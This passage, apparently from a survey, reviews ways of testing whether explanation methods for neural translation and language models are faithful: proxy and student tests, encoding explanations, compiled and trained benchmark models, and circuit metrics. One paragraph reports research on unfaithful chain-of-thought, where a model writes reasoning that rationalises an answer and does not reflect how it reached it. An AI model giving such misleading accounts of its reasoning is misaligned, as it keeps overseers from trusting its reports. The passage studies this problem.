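If *Buch* is the reason the model wrote *book*, someone who sees only *Buch* should have a good chance of guessing *book*. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a score, which they call fidelity. At each step of a translation, they keep the $k$ source words and the $k$ words of the target prefix that a method rates most relevant. A second network, the proxy, sees only these words and has to predict the word that the translation model chose. The score of a method $\phi$ is

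$$\min_{Q}\,\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log Q\big(f(c)\mid W_\phi^k(c);\,\theta\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the full context (the source sentence and the target prefix), $f(c)$ is the translation model's most probable next word, and $W_\phi^k(c)$ is the set of selected words. $Q$ is the proxy, with parameters $\theta$. A low score means some proxy can predict the model's choices well.

Nobody can try every possible proxy, so they trained three types: a feedforward network, a recurrent network and a self-attention network. They trained each on words selected in the training corpus and scored it on held-out sentences. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 5.5 equally likely words.

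The four methods were attention, prediction difference, the gradient norm (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components) and the weighted gradient (the gradient times the embedding, without smoothing). Three of the researchers helped introduce prediction difference in 2019. The table shows perplexities for a small German-English Transformer with $k = 1$.

| Method | Feedforward proxy | Recurrent proxy | Self-attention proxy | Translation model with other words masked |
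|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 54.3 |
| Gradient norm | 11.3 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 193.4 |
| Attention | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 196.9 |
| Weighted gradient | 131.2 | 126.7 | 119.5 | 13,400 |

The last column shows an alternative that takes less computation and needs no proxy. It masks every word except the selected ones and measures how well the translation model predicts the word it originally produced. This works badly. Guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 8,876, and the masked model does worse than that with the words selected by the weighted gradient. The model was trained on whole sentences, so when given only two words it can assign high probability to the wrong word. The score therefore depends on both the quality of the selected words and how the model handles unfamiliar input.

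The masked model's ranking was also unstable. On random samples of a Chinese-English test set, it matched the ranking for the full set 53% to 75% of the time, depending on the sample size. The trained proxies matched it at least 97% of the time, even with samples of 1%. With the self-attention proxy, the explanation methods for the Transformer ranked in the same order on all six translation tasks, which ranged from 167,000 to 40.8 million sentence pairs. Prediction difference came first, followed by gradient norm, attention and weighted gradient. On the German-English task, the order also held for larger $k$ and when the model translated freely.

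### Comparing the two rankings

Li and colleagues compared this order with the one from human word links on three test sets. Lower is better for both scores.

| Test set | Score | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, small training corpus | Perplexity | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| | AER | 50.6% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 79.2% |
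| Chinese-English, large training corpus | Perplexity | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| | AER | 32.7% | 49.3% | 42.1% | 79.2% |
| German-English, large training corpus | Perplexity | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 194.7 |
| | AER | 34.1% | 48.1% | 48.7% | 73.5% |

The rankings by alignment error rate (AER) and by perplexity agree on two of the three datasets. On the third, the large Chinese-English one, attention beats the gradient norm by AER but loses by perplexity. The researchers find this reasonable, since perplexity reflects the model and AER reflects human judgement. They also note that the perplexity ranking is the same on all three datasets, while the AER ranking varies. This consistency suggests that the perplexity ranking is not just noise, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

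The two scores agree on 17 of 18 comparisons, which come from six pairs of methods on each of three test sets. However, 15 of the 18 involve prediction difference, which always ranks first, or the weighted gradient, which always ranks last. The other three compare attention with the gradient norm, whose AER is 2.1 points lower than attention's on one set, 7.2 points higher on another and 0.6 points lower on the third. The 0.6-point difference is negligible, given that the choice of layer alone can change attention's error rate by tens of points. The results on the three sets are also not independent, because they come from the same four methods applied to similar models.

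The study shows that both scores distinguish a very good method from a very bad one. It doesn't show whether AER correctly ranks two methods of similar quality, which is the harder and more common problem. The smoothed version of the weighted gradient, which did much better in the tests by Ding and colleagues, would have been a more useful method to compare.

Whether AER agrees with faithfulness also depends on the faithfulness score. When faithfulness is measured with the masked translation model, attention ranks ahead of the gradient norm on both the large Chinese-English set (336 to 435) and the German-English set (1,862 to 2,828). AER gives the same ranking on the Chinese-English set but not on the German-English set. There are good reasons to trust the proxies more than the masked model, but someone who used only the masked model would have reported agreement and disagreement on different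 test sets from someone who used only the proxies.

Perplexity has the clear advantage of covering every target word. Annotators left 4.7% to 9.2% of the target words in these sets unlinked, and AER skips them. In one example, an English translation describes airfields crowded with airplanes *as a result of* flight delays, and the four italicized words have no counterpart in the Chinese. An explanation of why the model produced them can still be right or wrong. Li and colleagues don't report perplexities for the unlinked words alone, so we can't tell whether the methods rank differently on them.

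### Why a useful word may not be a cause

If the proxy could be any function at all, the minimum in the formula would equal the conditional entropy

$$H\big(f(c)\mid W_\phi^k(c)\big)$$

which is the uncertainty that remains about the output once we know the selected words. This depends on what the model outputs and on which words the method selects, but not on how the model uses them. Suppose one translation model produces *book* from the vector at *Buch* and another produces it from the vector next to it. If a method selects *Buch* for both, it gets the same score, although it describes only the first model correctly.

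GIZA++ would probably do well on this test too, even though it doesn't use the translation model, because a proxy given *Buch* can easily predict *book*.

The researchers' explanation for the success of prediction difference raises the same concern. They treated each set of selected words and the resulting output word as a translation rule and counted the distinct rules. Prediction difference produced 1.62 million, attention 1.97 million and the weighted gradient 2.62 million, so prediction difference made the most regular selections. Regular rules are easier for a proxy to learn. But some of a model's choices may have irregular causes, and an explanation that reflected those causes faithfully would get a worse perplexity.

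The selected words can also reveal which word the model chose. Prediction difference and both gradient scores are calculated for that word, whereas the model computes its attention weights before choosing. In translating *Sie kauft das Buch nicht*, for example, the model must write *does* after *She* because of *nicht*. A method might select *kauft* whenever the model writes *buys* and *Buch* whenever it writes *does*. A proxy could then learn this pattern and predict *does* from *Buch*, even though *Buch* has nothing to do with the choice and the method never selects *nicht*.

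Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem precisely. Let $x_v$ be the values of the selected inputs, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selects exactly those inputs. An explanation is "encoding" if, for some selections that occur in practice,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

In words, knowing which values the method selected gives information about the output $y$ that the values themselves don't. Their example is a method that explains a diagnosis by selecting the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither is a symptom, but anyone who knows this rule can infer the diagnosis from which one was selected.

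In translation with six source words and a three-word prefix, there are 18 ways to select one word from each, so information leaked by the choice itself can lower the perplexity by at most a factor of 18. The perplexities for attention and prediction difference differ by a factor of only 2.5 in the first table. Leakage could therefore explain the whole gap in principle, but the study doesn't measure how much leakage occurred.

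Such codes do arise when researchers train the explainer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a trained selector can signal an input's class by selecting a single feature. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) saw something close to this on movie reviews. They trained an explainer to select five words and a simple classifier, the "layperson", to recover the original classifier's prediction from them. When the explainer always had access to that prediction, the layperson recovered it 99.9% of the time. The explainer also selected far fewer different words, with an entropy of 3.7 compared with 9.4 for words selected by attention.

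Gradients and prediction difference are fixed formulas that aren't trained to send signals, so they could leak the answer only by accident. A translation experiment by Treviso and Martins suggests that access to the answer doesn't guarantee a good score. Their layperson predicted the next word of a recurrent English-German model from the whole target prefix and one source word. It was right 62.6% of the time when attention selected the source word, 35.2% when gradient times embedding did, and 22.0% without any source word. The gradient did much worse than attention even though it was calculated for the model's chosen word. This fits the results above, where attention also beats the weighted gradient. The experiment didn't include the gradient norm.

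Treviso and Martins keep the second model simple because a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. Li and colleagues instead look for the best proxy, which is also the one most able to learn a code from the choice of words. One remedy is to train the proxy on randomly selected words, so that it can't learn the method's selection patterns. EVAL-X, an existing score for classifiers, similarly rates selected words by what their values alone predict. Puli and colleagues prove that only non-encoding explanations can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. If explanations have to be short, though, an encoding one can still score higher than a non-encoding one.

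Even a score that detected every code would have the GIZA++ problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that select words statistically typical of the predicted label. They use nothing from the model except that label, but they scored well on EVAL-X at every length from 10 to 100 tokens.

### Giving a student the whole map

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took complete attribution maps, which have a score for every pair of source and target words, from a trained translation model (the teacher). They gave these maps to an untrained student model while it learned to translate from 220,000 sentence pairs, and also gave it a map with every test sentence. An attribution method's score is the increase in BLEU over a student without maps.

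They rescaled each map to values between 0 and 1. Before the softmax, they added the map to the student's attention scores, averaged the two, multiplied them, or replaced the scores with the map. Multiplying usually worked best. The table gives the BLEU scores for multiplication inside the encoder, with maps from a Marian-MT teacher.

| Map | German-English | French-English | Arabic-English |
|---|---|---|---|
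| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Layer Gradient × Activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| Saliency (gradient norm) | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| Input × Gradient | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

Value Zeroing sets one value vector to zero and measures how much the output vector changes. Layer Gradient × Activation multiplies the vectors of the last encoder layer by their gradients. The other five gradient methods trace the output back to the input embeddings.

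These gains are enormous because the researchers computed the maps for the reference translation, even on the test set, which they call an oracle setting. Each map therefore contains information about the translation that the student is supposed to produce. For example, *Gestern hat sie das Buch gekauft* could become *Yesterday she bought the book* or *She bought the book yesterday*. A map that links the first target word to *Gestern* shows that the reference begins with *Yesterday*, and the student gets a higher BLEU score for using the same order.

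One of their examples shows how strong this effect can be. For a German sentence meaning roughly that the speaker thought it would be finished, the student without maps produced *I thought it was finished*. With Value Zeroing maps, it produced *I thought this might be the end of it*, almost the same as the reference, *I thought that would be the end of it*. Little in the German favors *the end of it* over *finished*. The researchers therefore treat the scores as relative indicators of explanation quality, not as normal translation results.

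In the main experiment the student's target is a human translation, so the gain can't measure how faithfully a map explains the teacher's own choices. A second experiment used the teacher's translations as the target, with maps computed for those translations. German-English BLEU, now measured against the teacher's output, rose from 54.6 without maps to 75.4 with attention, 74.2 with Value Zeroing, 70.0 with Layer Gradient × Activation, 66.6 with Saliency and 59.7 with GradientSHAP. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but the student still receives a map computed for the translation it has to produce.

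The control experiments injected random maps and nearly diagonal ones. Both lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points, so the gains don't come from just any pattern. But neither control contains information about the particular translation, so they don't show whether a map has to describe the teacher's computation or only the translation. GIZA++ links for the same sentence pairs would test this, because they describe the translation and not the teacher.

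Maps helped in the encoder but rarely in cross-attention, even though a map between source and target words would naturally belong there. Multiplying the German-English attention map into cross-attention lowered BLEU by 0.2 points, and replacing the cross-attention scores with the map lowered it by 10.1. The largest gain for any method in any language was 4.7 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map no longer matches the translation once the student outputs something other than the reference. If the student starts with *She* and the map's first column is for *Yesterday*, the map points to the wrong source word from then on.

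In the encoder, both rows and columns of the attention matrix stand for source positions. An entry that linked *gekauft*, source word 6, to *bought*, target word 3, now affects the attention between source words 6 and 3, *gekauft* and *sie*. This makes no sense as a relation between the two German words, but the student can learn that it means "word 6 belongs in third place". The researchers similarly explain that the encoder makes information about future words available to the entire sentence. So the maps seem to help the student as a coded description of the translation rather than as explanations.

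### Gains follow how easily a map can be reproduced

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also investigated why some maps help more than others. They trained a small Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce a teacher's map from the source sentence and its translation. Across the eight methods, the overlap between the three highest-scoring source tokens in the real and reproduced maps correlated with BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97, but the similarity of the whole distributions predicted BLEU poorly.

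They conclude that the student benefits from what it can imitate. Each correlation rests on only eight methods, but the pattern was similar in all three language pairs. This conclusion also weakens the case for treating the gains as evidence of faithfulness. The Attributor receives the two sentences but none of the teacher's internal vectors, so it can reproduce only what follows regularly from the sentences, as word alignment mostly does. If the teacher relied on an unusual word in one sentence, a faithful map would show it, but the Attributor would probably not reproduce it. Like the proxy test, the student test favours regular explanations.

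### Why attention does better with a student than with a proxy

Attention ranks in the top two in the student test above but third of four in the proxy test. The gradient norm shows the clearest reversal. It beats attention in the proxy test, but in the student test on German-English it gains only 8.0 BLEU points, compared with 20.0 for attention. The two tests use different models and data, but they also measure different things.

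| Test | What the second model receives | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, perplexity (lower is better) | One source word and one prefix word | 13.9 | 10.8 | 119.5 |
| Treviso and Martins, correct predictions | One source word and the whole prefix | 62.6% | not tested | 35.2% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, gain in BLEU | The source sentence and a complete map | 20.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

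The proxy depends entirely on the words ranked highest. If attention's largest weight is on the final full stop, the proxy gets a full stop instead of *Buch*. The student already has the source sentence, so smaller weights in the map can still help it. For example, the attention of a second teacher, mBART, puts high weight on the last source token for every target word. Adding mBART's maps to the student's German-English scores lowered BLEU by 1.1 points and put attention sixth of the eight methods, but multiplying by the same maps raised BLEU by 12.9 points and put attention second.

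The timing of attention also matters less for the student. In the proxy test, attention is the only method that can't use the chosen word. A complete map also includes the next step, which in some layers gives accurate input links. These links are one position off, but a student could learn to correct a constant shift. The proxy test also requires each method to select a word from the target prefix, which attention may do badly, while the student's maps cover only source words.

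The proxy test measures how well a few top-ranked words predict the model's next word, and the student test measures how much a complete map helps a small Transformer reconstruct a known translation. Neither test directly shows that the translation model used those words.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) designed a student test that avoids the oracle problem. Student models learn to imitate a classifier with the help of its explanations, but receive only the text at test time. Encoding the classifier's answer in an explanation is therefore useless, because the explanation can help only by teaching the student something that carries over to new examples. Attention and Integrated Gradients performed best for text classification, and plain gradients were among the worst. Attention also did well in the student test for translation, but Integrated Gradients was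 well behind the leaders there. One of the two ways Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues used explanations was to train the student's attention to match the highlighted words, which may favour methods that select words much as attention does.

### Checking faithfulness scores against each other

Such disagreements are common outside translation too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with each other, and the method one score ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives one possible reason. Faithfulness scores based on removing words can unfairly penalise a method if its attributions lead to more or less information being removed than its competitors' do.

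Tests that use a second model have the same problem. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), the automatic student test of Pruthi and colleagues gave significantly different results from their own study with people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a student test with a judge-based test for question-answering language models. For explanations that listed important words in a fixed template, scores on the two tests correlated weakly or negatively.

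A faithfulness score can also systematically favour unfaithful explanations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines a score that treats the reasoning a language model writes before its answer as faithful if removing steps changes the answer. Judged against human labels, the score ranked a faithful example above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A likely reason is that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again without the missing steps, whereas removing steps from a rationalisation written to fit an answer may change that answer. Human labels of faithfulness are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, but the researchers found the same reversal when they used interventions to decide which reasoning was faithful.

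Researchers who propose a faithfulness score should therefore test it as thoroughly as others tested AER against translation quality. A simple first check is to score an explanation that can't be faithful. For translation, this could be the co-occurrence baseline from the 2019 study of prediction difference, which had a slightly lower AER than attention on German-English. If this baseline also got a lower perplexity than attention, or raised a student model's BLEU as much, the score would not distinguish an explanation of the model from a bilingual dictionary. Neither translation study reports this check.

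## Test cases in which the right explanation is known in advance

Researchers can design a test case so that they know the right explanation in advance, instead of asking people which words mattered. One way is to choose a task in which only certain words carry the information a model needs. Researchers then know which input is relevant, but not how the model uses it. The other way is to build the model from a program, or train it to follow one, so that they also know the mechanism. Knowing the relevant input is enough to test a method that ranks input words, but attention weights describe vectors inside the model, so testing them requires knowing the mechanism.

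### Tasks that fix the relevant input

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example of how human judgements can go wrong as a test of explanations. The surname *Kolstad* occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier trained on the collection probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

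Instead, they created hybrid documents by shuffling the sentences of many test documents and joining them ten at a time, then had a classifier assign a topic to each one. If the classifier chooses electronics, the evidence should lie in a sentence from an electronics post, so an explanation method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from such a post. A second test uses subject-verb agreement. A model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. For *the link provided by the editor above*, followed by *encourages*, the top-ranked word should be the subject, *link*.

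The table gives hit rates for the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each input contributed. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the model on random snippets of the text and fits a simple linear model to the results.

| Method | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts, words listed by a person | Subject of the verb |
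|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 67% | 25% | 7% | 63% |
| Gradient times embedding | 81% | 59% | 14% | 73% |
| Replacing one word with a zero vector | 74% | 60% | 19% | 86% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 91% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 76% | 67% |
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 6% | 27% |

On hybrid documents, the gradient norm does about as well as picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues assume this is because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In the proxy test on translation models, however, the gradient norm did far better than gradient times embedding. Hybrid documents mix evidence for rival classes, so they probably penalise a method with unsigned scores more than ordinary sentences would.

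LIMSSE is the best method on hybrid documents but does poorly on agreement, where always choosing the word just before the verb would score 66%. Its snippets are at most six words long, so it can't detect that a verb depends on a subject further away. Replacing one word with a zero vector does reasonably well on hybrid newsgroup posts but rarely picks a word from the person's list. The two columns use different documents, but the gap suggests that a method can look much worse when judged against human lists than when tested on the classifier's own decision.

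The known answers have exceptions. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in *few if any events in history are*, the word *few* is a good clue to the plural although it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute scores unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. The comparisons are valid only if the exceptions affect all methods equally. A method that correctly reports a model's reliance on *few* would score lower on such phrases than one that always picks nouns.

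### Agreement in language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, applied the agreement test to larger models, in line with the 2019 advice to use such tasks instead of word alignment. They divided the nouns before the verb into cues, which have the same grammatical number as the correct verb, and attractors, which have the other number. In *the consultant that loves the parents*, the cue is *consultant* and the attractor is *parents*. The test covers both correct and incorrect predictions. If the model correctly predicts a singular verb, the highest-scoring cue should score higher than the highest-scoring attractor. If it wrongly predicts a plural verb, the attractor should score higher.

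A model's choice of verb depends on more than whether the subject is singular or plural. After *At the polling station people*, the verb should be plural because of *people*, but *polling station* makes *vote* more likely than *sing*. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's final layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural, and left the rest unchanged. This makes the test fairer, but the explanation now concerns the new prediction rather than the original choice of word. They tested pronoun gender in the same way.

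The table shows how often three saliency methods passed the tests; guessing would pass about half the time. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

| Model | Method | Number, news text | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gradient times embedding | 55.1% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 78.1% |
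| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 89.5% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 73.4% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 80.6% |
| LSTM | Gradient times embedding | 45.2% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 95.0% | 79.9% | 98.4% |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 81.6% | 88.8% | 58.5% | 88.1% |

SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, is clearly best for the Transformer. For the LSTM, plain gradients do worse than guessing on all four sets.

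A method can pass this test and still be unreliable in other respects. Ding and Koehn also replaced words in ways that should not affect the model's reasoning, such as *grandmother* with *aunt*, and compared the scores before and after. With a third type of network, the quasi-recurrent network, SmoothGrad passed 79% of the constructed gender cases, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.18 to 0.24.

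One test sentence begins *The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery*, and a small Transformer correctly predicts a singular verb. The subject is *fact*, but all three methods give *recovery* the highest score. They still pass the test because *recovery* is also singular. The test can't show whether all three methods are wrong or the model got the right number from the wrong noun. Ruling out the second possibility would require a task in which only one word carries the information needed for the prediction.

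### An illustration: translation with a fixed dictionary

Consider an invented translation task that does this. Each source sentence has four tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of ten. A fixed dictionary $d$ assigns a different target token to each, and the translation keeps the order:

$$y_i = d(x_i)$$

For example, *ka mo ti su* might become *7 2 9 4*. The target prefix and the source tokens other than $x_i$ carry no information about $y_i$, so a model that ignored $x_i$ would predict $y_i$ correctly only one time in ten. If a model translates every sentence correctly, we know without looking inside it that each output token must depend on the source token in the same position.

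Two models can satisfy this condition in different ways. In model A, the encoder leaves each token's information where it is. In model B, the encoder moves each token's information one position to the right, and the last token's to position 1. The decoder in each model attends to the position that holds the information it needs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Position with all the attention for the second output token | 2 | 3 |
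| Alignment error rate (AER) of the attention weights | 0 | 1 |
| Output token that changes if we replace source token 2 | second | second |
| Output token that changes if we replace the encoder vector at position 3 | third | second |

The models translate every sentence identically, yet one has a perfect AER and the other the worst possible. Model B's attention is still correct, because the vector at position 3 holds the information from *mo*, not *ti*. Koehn and Knowles's German-English model, whose attention was one word off, may have worked like this.

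A saliency method that ranks source tokens should rank *mo* first for both models, so we can fairly test the method against the known input. To test attention, we also need to know where the encoder put the information, which we can't determine from the task alone because of context mixing.

### Models compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that calculates a Transformer's weights from a program instead of training them, so researchers know the model's mechanism in advance. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. The compiler turns operations on single positions into feedforward layers, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the model's vectors, so researchers can read its value at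 every layer.

One program sorts numbers. Given *3 1 2*, the first attention layer and the feedforward layer after it count how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives its place in the output. A second attention layer then moves each number to its place. For the first output, *1*, the second attention layer puts essentially all its weight on the *1* in the input. But if we replace the *3* with *0*, the first output becomes *0*, so it also depends on the *3*, which received almost no weight. The attention weights and the replacement test are both right, because an earlier layer compared the numbers.

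Compiled models also contain attention sinks with a known purpose. In ordinary compiled heads, the marker at the beginning of the text can receive the attention weight when no other token meets the program's condition. In a head that counts tokens, the marker's weight encodes the count. If $w$ tokens meet the condition, the marker receives a weight of $1/(1+w)$, which the next layer converts back to $w$. For example, a weight of 0.25 means that the count is 3.

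Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they don't store several variables in overlapping dimensions, as trained models are thought to do. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a compression of their vectors while keeping the other weights fixed. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate. It was also trained to match the original's layer outputs, but its own outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to them (1 would mean the same direction). It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. So accurate results and restricted training were not enough to preserve the original mechanism exactly.

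### Models trained to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a model with ordinary-looking weights while using interventions to control its mechanism. They run the model on one input but replace a chosen component's output with its value on another input. Training penalises the model when its output differs from the compiled model's output under the same intervention.

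One of the programs calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are *x*. For *x a c x*, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Suppose we replace the values of the component that detects *x* with its values from *a x x a*. If the new model follows the program, its output should become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

This doesn't stop components outside the intended circuit from affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss:

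$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))\big)$$

Here $b$ is the original input, $y_b$ its correct output, $s$ the other input, and $V$ a component outside the circuit. Replacing $V$'s value on $b$ with its value on $s$ should leave the output unchanged. The full collection, InterpBench, has 86 such models.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to test five methods for finding the connections in a circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, while edge attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. A variant of edge attribution patching averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and another version of it learns which connections to keep. ACDC did significantly better than every method except the variant with averaged gradients,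 and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. Its poor result may partly reflect how the models were trained, because their gradients were very small, possibly as a result of training them until they passed every intervention test.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (August 2026) reran these methods on 16 cases, 15 of them from InterpBench, in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. The area under the curve in the table below is the chance that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. For the other two columns, each method could select no more connections than the true circuit has. All figures are medians.

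| Method | Area under the curve | Selected connections that are correct | True connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |

ACDC looks almost perfect by the first measure but misses nearly half the true connections. A typical true circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's connections, so a method can rank most of the others low and still put many wrong ones near the top. The ranking of methods also depends on how Tan and colleagues draw the curve. When they use ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible threshold, ACDC drops from first place to below both of their new methods.

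They also measured how well the selected connections preserve the model's behaviour. Subnetwork probing on connections did almost as well as ACDC and much better than plain edge attribution patching, although it found fewer true connections than either. Preserving behaviour therefore does not prove that a method has found the intended mechanism.

The intended mechanism is known only approximately. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, some outside the circuit had large effects. They say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but they also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Replacing components with their average values gave the expected result when done one component at a time, but not always when done for all of them together. In the model that calculates the fraction of *x*, when everything outside the circuit was replaced, no outputs were within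 0.05 of the correct values, and about 84% were within 0.25. For later models, they changed the training to replace several components outside the circuit at once, so that one could not act as a backup for another.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter approach for small circuits. A solver either confirms that an explanation matches a circuit on every input in a declared set or returns a counterexample. This can remove the uncertainty of testing only a sample, but the method isn't intended for arbitrary language models.

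### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

These models may be too small and simple to represent ordinary language models. InterpBench's circuits have about two components on average, and many of its tasks are as simple as doubling each number. It is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its models because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others. Results may not transfer even between trained language models. When Ding and Koehn trained a quasi-recurrent network with one fewer layer to imitate the original, the pass rate of Integrated Gradients on constructed number sentences rose from 79.7% to 98.1%.

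Lindner and colleagues reply that compiled models test only whether a method meets a minimum standard. Gupta and colleagues claim more strongly that a method which can't find accurate circuits in their models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is plausible when a method fails because it can't handle even a simple mechanism. But Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on features that only real models have, and the tiny gradients in InterpBench show how an artificial model can put a method at a disadvantage, so researchers need to know why a method failed before they count the failure against it elsewhere.

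*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on transfer. The researchers gave language model agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked them to work out what each component does. The circuits come from little-known programs, so the agents were unlikely to have memorised the answers. The best agent chose the right one of five roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the overall task, with 83% correct, and its descriptions of components scored marginally higher than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

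Khan and colleagues then tested three agents on a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude described eight components correctly and Gemini only one. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, and the reference descriptions came from the researchers' own interventions rather than from a program. Still, near-equal scores on artificial circuits did not predict this difference.

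Neither Tracr nor InterpBench includes a translation model with cross-attention, but interchange training could produce one. Researchers could train model B, from the dictionary example, so that replacing the encoder vector at position 3 changes only the second output token. A correct account of the vectors the decoder uses would then have an AER of 1.

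## The same measurement choices in tests of language model circuits

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right circuit in advance. Researchers who propose a circuit usually test it by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. This test doesn't depend on what people find reasonable, so it meets Jacovi and Goldberg's main demand. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a part, what to put in place of the disabled parts, and how to combine results from many prompts and circuit sizes. These decisions can change the score as much as the extraction rule changes alignment error rate (AER).

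### How researchers score a circuit

The most studied test case is indirect object identification. After *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*, a model should write *Mary*. Researchers measure its preference by the logit difference, the model's score for *Mary* before the softmax minus its score for *John*. To test a circuit, they run the model on this sentence but replace the output of every component outside the circuit, often with that component's output on a similar sentence where the answer is *John*. The components inside the circuit compute as usual from the resulting inputs.

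Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the logit difference of the intact model, $m(C)$ is the difference when everything outside the circuit is replaced, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the difference when every component is replaced. If the logit difference is 3 for the intact model, −3 for the fully replaced model, and 1.5 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

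If the circuit had a logit difference of 6, its faithfulness would be 1.5. Scores above 1 do occur, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) attributes them to replacements that remove pathways working against the right answer. A circuit with a score of 1.5 favors the right answer more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain, so it is no better an explanation than a circuit with a score of 0.5.

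### What replaces the missing parts

Wang and colleagues (2023) published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 and reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They used the simpler ratio $m(C)/m(N)$, which would be 50% in the example above. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept this circuit fixed and varied the test.

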